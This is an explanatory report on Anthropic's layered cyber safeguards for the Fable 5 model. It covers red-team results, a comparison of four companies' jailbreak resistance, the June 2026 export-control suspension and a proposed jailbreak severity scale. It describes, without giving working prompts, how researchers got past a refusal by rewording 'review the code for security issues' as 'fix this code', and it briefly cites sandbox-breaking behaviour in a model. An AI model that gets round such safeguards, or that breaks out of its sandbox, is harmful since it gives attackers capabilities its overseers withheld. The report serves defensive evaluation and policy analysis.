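Anthropic screens all traffic to Fable 5 in two stages. First, a probe checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, for signs of hacking. If the probe flags a conversation, the system passes it to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful cyber work. The system then blocks or allows the conversation based on both results. When it blocks a conversation, most of Anthropic's products send the request to Opus 4.8 and notify the user.

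The probe is cheap to run because it uses numbers the model has to compute anyway. The more expensive classifier then has to read only the suspicious conversations. The drawback is that an attack can get through if either stage misses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe flags 99% of harmful requests and the system goes on to block 98% of those:

share blocked = 0.99 × 0.98 = 97%

Disguising a request may work less well against the probe than against a text-only classifier, because the model has to identify the request's real meaning before it can answer.

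To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful conversations and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, along with attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave most of the weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

Refusal training is separate from the classifiers. In June, after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the classifiers. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples. Opus 4.8 may have written them after a fallback, which would mean the safeguards had worked without the researcher noticing.

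Access controls and later review of stored conversations add two more layers. Although review happens after the model has answered, it can stop an attacker from getting many more answers.

### The four categories

In its July list of what Fable 5 should block, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Reason for the category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
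| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or could cause very serious harm | Tampering with the controls of a water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Attackers and authorised testers do the same work | Breaking out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain the programs inside it | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Helps defenders more than attackers | Scanning systems that anyone can reach from the internet | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
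| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Installing patches | Allow |

Vulnerability discovery falls into two of these categories. It is low-risk if other widely available models can find the flaws, and high-risk if only Fable 5 can. The boundary therefore moves whenever another company releases a better model. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can be sure how difficult a flaw is to find before finding it.

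### The safety margin

Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these the safety margin. In an invented example, the classifiers rate the danger of each request from 0 to 100, giving a malicious request 80 and an honest but slightly suspicious one 40. If Anthropic blocks everything above 50, the honest request gets through, but so does the malicious one if an attacker finds a disguise that lowers its rating by 35 points, to 45. If Anthropic blocks everything above 30 instead, it stops the disguised request but also blocks the honest one.

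Safeguards with a wide margin also block some harmless requests, and many jailbreaks unlock only those. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks. It gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, so it is less serious than a universal one.

Anthropic has since relaxed the policy by letting Opus 5, and then Fable 5.1, look for flaws in source code. Both models' classifiers can apply this rule without judging how hard a flaw is to find. The rule favours companies that keep their source code private, but not open-source projects, whose code attackers can read as easily as defenders can.

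Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 blocks far fewer ordinary defensive tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that November's Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

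A classifier may raise fewer false alarms because it is better or just because it has a narrower safety margin. Anthropic has some evidence that Fable 5.1's classifier improved. It still caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test set, and an automated attacker found it about as hard to get past as Fable 5's.

### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

For most of its June tests, Anthropic wrote hacking tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw, building ransomware and taking over a target system. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if Fable 5 failed, the cause was probably its safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Some testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

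| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
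| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | Nothing |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks |

AISI's result is the most worrying because its testers took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. Two days later, they still couldn't reliably get the model to complete a whole attack. They were working on changes that might have achieved this when Anthropic released Fable 5. AISI cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, since it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

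Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They blocked whole attacks throughout AISI's testing, but blocked single answers for only hours. A novice who needs the model to do everything would still have been stuck, but an expert could make good use of a few answers.

At the end of June, Anthropic described all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, including the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. AISI's results do not seem to fit that description, because exploiting flaws belongs to the high-risk category. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch.

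Participants in the public bug bounty, which pays people for successful jailbreaks, spent roughly 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. But unlike real attackers, they couldn't automate their attacks through the API (the connection that lets other programs use the model) or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI got further in far less time, which suggests that skill and tools matter much more than hours spent.

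Anthropic's automated attacker used a version of Opus 4.7, trained without refusals, to direct the model under attack, and it could go back and try again after a block. It got Opus 4.7 with its normal safeguards to complete 73% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. This is a large improvement, but the test may overstate how well Fable 5 resists attack, because Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated attackers. An outsider with a different approach might succeed more often.

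In one such approach, Trajectory Labs used a single jailbreak strategy to exploit a Firefox flaw, one of the harder tasks, but the strategy didn't unlock hacking tasks in general. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Later tests of Fable 5.1 had similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by combining its output with critical steps from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, the testers gained little from Fable 5.1. The result also shows a limit of the classifiers, which can't monitor what a user does with another company's model.

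Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both dual-use, and no working exploits in 24 scenarios with known flaws.

These tests also give developers a chance to fix jailbreaks before criminals find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Anthropic had opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 about a month earlier. If a developer has no such programme, a jailbreak of its models may work for longer because nobody reports it.

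### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Anthropic's tests provide little information about how its safeguards compare with other companies'. In July, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on models from four developers. It built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

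The attacks covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each field had 72 harmful requests. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one field. To save money, it first tried each attack on a few requests and ran only the promising attacks on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
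|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These costs are for a jailbreak in any of the five fields. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost $24.

The software FAR.AI used to judge the answers missed 11.4% of the successful cyber jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. A jailbreak that worked on 80% of hacking requests might therefore score about 71% and not count as universal. These misses could hide a few borderline cases, but they can't explain a gap between 385 and zero.

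FAR.AI also counted only answers in a chat, while Anthropic's tests required the model to carry out tasks. AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 got answers to single questions, so it might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's definition if it worked on enough questions.

### What the cost figures mean

Leaving out some corrections, the cost of a random search is

cost of finding a jailbreak = cost of testing one attack ÷ share of attacks that work

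About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5 and one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could estimate only a minimum cost for those two models. After 1,000 failures in a row, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million combinations, so anywhere from none to hundreds of thousands of them might work on Fable 5.

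The estimate is most useful for predicting what a low-skilled attacker can do with public methods and a small budget. In July, such an attacker could probably have afforded to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but would probably have given up on the other two.

A skilled attacker wouldn't search at random. The expert's attacks worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% for random ones. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more to run but can work on well-guarded models when fixed attacks fail. The $14,000 minimum is therefore least informative about the attackers most likely to break Fable 5.

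FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but AISI had found one in six hours and could not verify that OpenAI's fix worked. The fix may have been working by the time FAR.AI ran its tests, but a model can pass a test like FAR.AI's and still be jailbroken by experts within a day.

A state could easily afford $14,000. It would care more about whether its staff could find a jailbreak at all, how long the jailbreak would last and whether the developer would notice. FAR.AI's figure covers only the cost of finding a jailbreak, which an attacker who obtains an existing one can avoid. But a developer that bans accounts during the search could make it much more expensive.

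### Why the weakest safeguards matter

FAR.AI argues that because attackers can switch models, the overall safety of frontier models depends heavily on those with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI's own researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write harmful test requests. They used other open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

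But the easiest model to jailbreak may not be much use. An attacker wants the most capable model they can afford to break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models would let a gang succeed in this many of 100 break-ins:

| Model | Successful break-ins if jailbroken | Cost of finding a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $20,000 |
| B | 30 | $300 |
| C | 10 | $0 |

A gang with $1,000 to spend will choose model B. It still succeeds 30 times if A's developer makes A ten times as expensive to break, but only 10 times if B's developer raises the cost of breaking B to $20,000, because the gang then has to use C. B's developer can therefore do much more than A's to limit this gang's attacks, although A is the more dangerous model. Stronger safeguards on A would matter a great deal against an attacker with $50,000, who would choose A.

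FAR.AI's results show that an attacker could cheaply get help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, but not how useful that help was, because FAR.AI didn't measure how well either model could hack. Getting answers to written questions may also be far less useful than having a model that can carry out an attack.

An attacker can sometimes avoid a model's safeguards by using an older model from the same company. Anthropic designed its June tasks so that Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers blocking cyber requests, could usually complete them. Someone who wanted to complete those tasks would have had little reason to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards matter for work that the older models can't do, such as most of the browser exploits that Opus 4.8 failed to finish.

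A more capable model doesn't automatically have better safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the GPT-5 period, Davies reported that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Testers had broken every system, but the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, and Davies attributed the increase to engineering effort. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that an expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other fields.

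Two more recent rankings from F5, a company that sells security products, gave different results. In August, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first for security, and it ranked Grok 4.5 last. In the later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a version of Grok 4.7 was third and Fable 5.1 was seventh. SpaceXAI may have greatly improved its safeguards. But Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, so its fall from first place is a reason to be cautious about F5's ranking.

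FAR.AI proposes, as a minimum standard, that every developer's models withstand common jailbreaks, using defences that other companies already run. Governments could require this of any company that sells them AI. The standard would do the most good where a capable model has weak safeguards, like model B in the example. It would help much less with open-weight models, because developers can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, as *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out.

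## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and how to judge a bypass

Every developer's safeguards will sometimes fail, so somebody has to judge how much each failure matters. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. The US government treated the bypass as a threat to national security, while Anthropic thought it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

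### From launch to suspension

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could let the government examine their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials would help choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

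The scheme did not exist yet when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection.

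According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

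Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

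Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for that model, but not for Fable 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### What the government feared

Reuters, which had seen Lutnick's letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

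Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a fuller account that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave on 13 June. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos' unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company denies refusing to fix anything.

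Officials also told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The news outlet Semafor reported another motive for the suspension, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

The government's reasoning makes sense if the bypass did what officials claimed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. The same bypass in a weaker model would matter less. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

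In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other department had reviewed the letter, and that Kessler said none had to. He referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of the Commerce Department.

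The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and that three of its advisory opinions to that effect were still on its website. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### What the Amazon researchers did

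Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, has given the best public description of the report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic asked for her opinion but isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues", and it refused. Then they asked it to "fix this code", and it did. Through several manual steps, they turned its answers into scripts for testing the patches.

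Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use a request to fix code to look for flaws. A script that tests a patch can also help an attacker, because it may work by triggering the flaw in the unpatched version. Anthropic said that in one case the model produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws.

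Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals also argued, in an open letter, that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at this work. Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote that her fellow signatories hadn't read the report.

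According to Anthropic, CAISI assessed the safeguards on both the pre-incident and post-incident versions of Fable 5 favourably. This is awkward for the government because Kessler had named CAISI as the source of the government's risk assessments. But the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, and safeguards that are strong in general can still have a specific weakness.

Anthropic's comparison also doesn't cover what the method might achieve on harder code. Amazon's researchers tested it on flaws that weaker models could find. An attacker would try it on software whose flaws nobody had found, and Fable 5 might succeed there where Opus 4.8 failed. Anthropic could have checked this by asking both models to fix such software, but its account covers only the flaws in the report.

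In Anthropic's own tests on OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 in finding flaws by about 18 percentage points, so a bypass that unlocked all of Fable 5's skill at finding flaws might have given attackers roughly that much advantage. The lead in complete exploits was far larger, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes the bypass producing anything close to that. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that the bypass unlocked the model's full abilities, but it doesn't show that the bypass was useless to attackers either.

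### The fix and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Both may be right, because a classifier can learn to recognise the requests in the report, but attackers and honest programmers both ask for repairs, so blocking more attackers will tend to block more honest programmers too.

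Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the classifier would flag. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called the result "friendly fire" and predicted that most of the organisations in greatest need of AI's help would never qualify for Mythos.

Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The fix therefore withholds very little for the flaws in the report. It can make a difference only for harder flaws, but Anthropic maintained that the bypass hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models. If so, programmers get more false alarms for almost no gain in security, though the fix did help restore access to the model.

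Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials. Besides offering the classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its threat reports before publishing them, take part in the new clearinghouse and provide computing power for government research.

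These commitments look less voluntary than the scheme in the June order. Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's pathway. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 13 June, before any of these commitments, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the export-control letter amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

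### The broken rule or the uplift

Sacks stressed that somebody had got past the guardrails. Anthropic stressed how little the attacker would gain. These are different tests of seriousness, and a failure can pass one and fail the other:

| What happens | Does it break a rule? | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 writes an exploit demonstration that much weaker models can also write | Yes | Almost none |
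| A jailbreak gets Fable 5 to write a browser exploit that no other public model can | Yes | High |
| Fable 5 finds a flaw that other models miss while doing work its safeguards allow | No | Possibly high |

Officials can see at once that a model did something it was supposed to refuse. Measuring uplift takes longer because it means testing many other models, while attackers may already be using the bypass. The first results may also be a poor guide to what the bypass can do, as with Amazon's easy flaws.

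But Anthropic objected on the day of the ban that if every broken rule justified withdrawing a model, developers could hardly release any. A mathematical proof supports this objection. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

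Judging a bypass by whether it broke a model's rules also penalises developers who set strict ones. Amazon's researchers needed a bypass only because Fable 5 had refused to review the code. A model that reviews any code on request can't be bypassed in this way, even if it finds the same flaws. It seems better to investigate whenever a rule is broken, then base the response on the uplift.

### Anthropic's severity scale

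Anthropic proposed a way of measuring this on the day the government lifted the controls, and published a fuller draft in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
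| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work turns the method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. For example, if each level were four times as serious as the one below, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

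It may seem odd to add the scores, because the dangers multiply. A jailbreak that does ten times the damage per attacker and reaches ten times as many attackers is about 100 times as dangerous. But adding works if the scores are logarithms:

log(damage per attacker × number of attackers) = log(damage per attacker) + log(number of attackers)

The exception is a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do. It is harmless however many people have it, but adding up the scores would still give it points for being easy to find and use. The draft therefore rates any jailbreak with zero capability gain CJS-0, without scoring the other factors.

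Reviewers can raise the level that the sum produces but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed an especially dangerous flaw, if the developer can't fix it soon, or if attackers could combine it with another one. This rule stops a developer from arguing for a lower level afterwards, but the developer can still give low scores on the four axes.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that worked only on that flaw would have scored zero for breadth, but reviewers could have raised the level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software.

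If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The only difference between the two cases is what the attacker could do without the model.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0. "Fix this code" would score very high for discoverability, since anyone might type it by accident, but that score wouldn't count because scoring stops when capability gain is zero. If the method could uncover harder flaws, capability gain would be above zero and the other three axes would count. The scale therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute in June, but it would have shown that both sides needed a test of whether the method could find harder flaws, which nobody had reported. The draft also doesn't say clearly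 whether reviewers could raise a jailbreak from CJS-0 on the grounds that, as Moussouris argued, the developer can't fix it.

### Who sets the baseline and who grades

The capability gain depends on which tools the grader compares the jailbreak with. In June, a full bypass might have been worth 18 points compared with Opus 4.8. Later that summer, Anthropic released Opus 5 and let the public use it to search source code. Compared with Opus 5, the same bypass would have been worth less than one point.

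This comparison fairly measures what the bypass adds, because attackers could by then use Opus 5. But it also lets a developer make its past failures look less serious by releasing another capable model. If several companies cite each other's models, the baseline can keep rising without anyone deciding that the overall danger is acceptable. The comparison is also fair only if the other models would answer an attacker. Anthropic did say that other public models had found the flaws in the demonstration without a bypass.

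In June, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and announced the result while its newest product was off the market. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares companies that grade jailbreaks of their own models to software vendors that score flaws in their own products. Its writer would prefer that an independent body do the grading, such as OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project.

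He also draws a lesson from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale for software flaws. The US government recently stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS scores, partly because a severe flaw may be on a machine that nobody can reach. Similarly, jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than using the same method on an AI agent that controls a company's servers, but the draft scale scores the method without accounting for where the model is running.

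*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade it. The four grading axes are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people can obtain it, and depth, which distinguishes a single answer from a long task that the model carries out alone. Depth would capture the difference AISI found in Fable 5, whose safeguards failed on single answers long before they failed on several steps of an attack.

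Government graders may not be neutral either. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection with the ban. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made the dispute worse. An outside laboratory could do the grading with less at stake, using comparison models it had chosen and publicly named before anyone reported a jailbreak.

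Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and was still working with its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to turn it into an agreed standard.

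## Where attackers can get comparable ability without safeguards

The central question in the dispute over Fable 5 was what attackers could already do with other models. The answer also determines how long restricting Mythos can delay them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected the model's abilities to spread. On 29 September it wrote that comparable models "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete exploits on its own.

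Attackers can also steal access to a hosted model, pay a criminal service that runs on one, or try to copy it. In many of those cases the developer can still notice and step in, whereas it can't recall a model that someone has already downloaded.

### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. In July it compared two Chinese open-weight models with the frontier in this way:

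| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less trust in the network results because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck on one because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job, and the scores don't show which.

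Estimates that cover more than hacking vary about as much. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on tests of cyber, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's average gap since January was four months. One reason for the difference is that CAISI tested a single model, while Epoch AI used the most capable open-weight models.

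These figures also go out of date quickly. AISI tested a preview of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but in August DeepSeek replaced it with a final version that scored 62.7 on a test of coding agents, up from 12.8. On the same day, Alibaba released the weights of a flagship Qwen model for the first time. *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道* (吕倩, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives no hacking scores for either model. AISI's result may understate the final DeepSeek version's hacking ability, and the Qwen model's is unclear.

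### Exploit development caught up first

In July, open-weight models still looked far behind at writing exploits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 then scored 32% in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 completed a single exploit.

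Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September. In Anthropic's tests, it completed exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

This appears to have been ExploitBench, since 410 attempts would be ten tries at each of its 41 flaws. If so, we can compare GLM-5.3 with the other models that Anthropic ran 410 times. It did far better than Opus 4.8, which completed 2 exploits, but far worse than Mythos 5, which completed 132. So when its weights came out, GLM-5.3 roughly matched a model from April and fell well short of one from June. That puts open-weight models three to five months behind closed ones at writing exploits. The lag grows again after each release, because a downloaded model stays the same while closed developers release new ones.

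Anthropic predicted that comparable models would arrive in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived about three months after that prediction, so comparable exploit-writing ability came sooner than forecast. But GLM-5.3 is only one model, while the forecast was about many companies and covers a period that has only just begun.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a commercial reason to call GLM-5.3 dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that CAISI's tests support Anthropic's conclusions.

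With GLM-5.3 as the attacker's best substitute, we can estimate how much each restriction withholds. These figures assume that the safeguards hold and that all the results come from the same test:

| Restricted model | Its exploits per 100 attempts | Best substitute's exploits per 100 attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in June | 32 | 0.5 (Opus 4.8) | 32 |
| Mythos Preview in September | 14 | 12 (GLM-5.3) | 2 |
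| Mythos 5.1 in September | 54 | 12 (GLM-5.3) | 42 |

Restricting Mythos Preview now achieves almost nothing on this measure. Restricting Anthropic's newest model keeps more from attackers than it did in June, because Anthropic's models have improved faster than the substitutes. Whether the extra exploits the newest model can produce matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs only one Chrome exploit can run GLM-5.3 until it produces one.

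### Finding flaws is harder to compare

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a small practice system to recover a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. GLM-5.2's score was about three fifths of Mythos Preview's, compared with less than two fifths on ExploitBench. But whoever builds a puzzle includes a flaw for the player to find, and an attacker can't be sure that real software has one.

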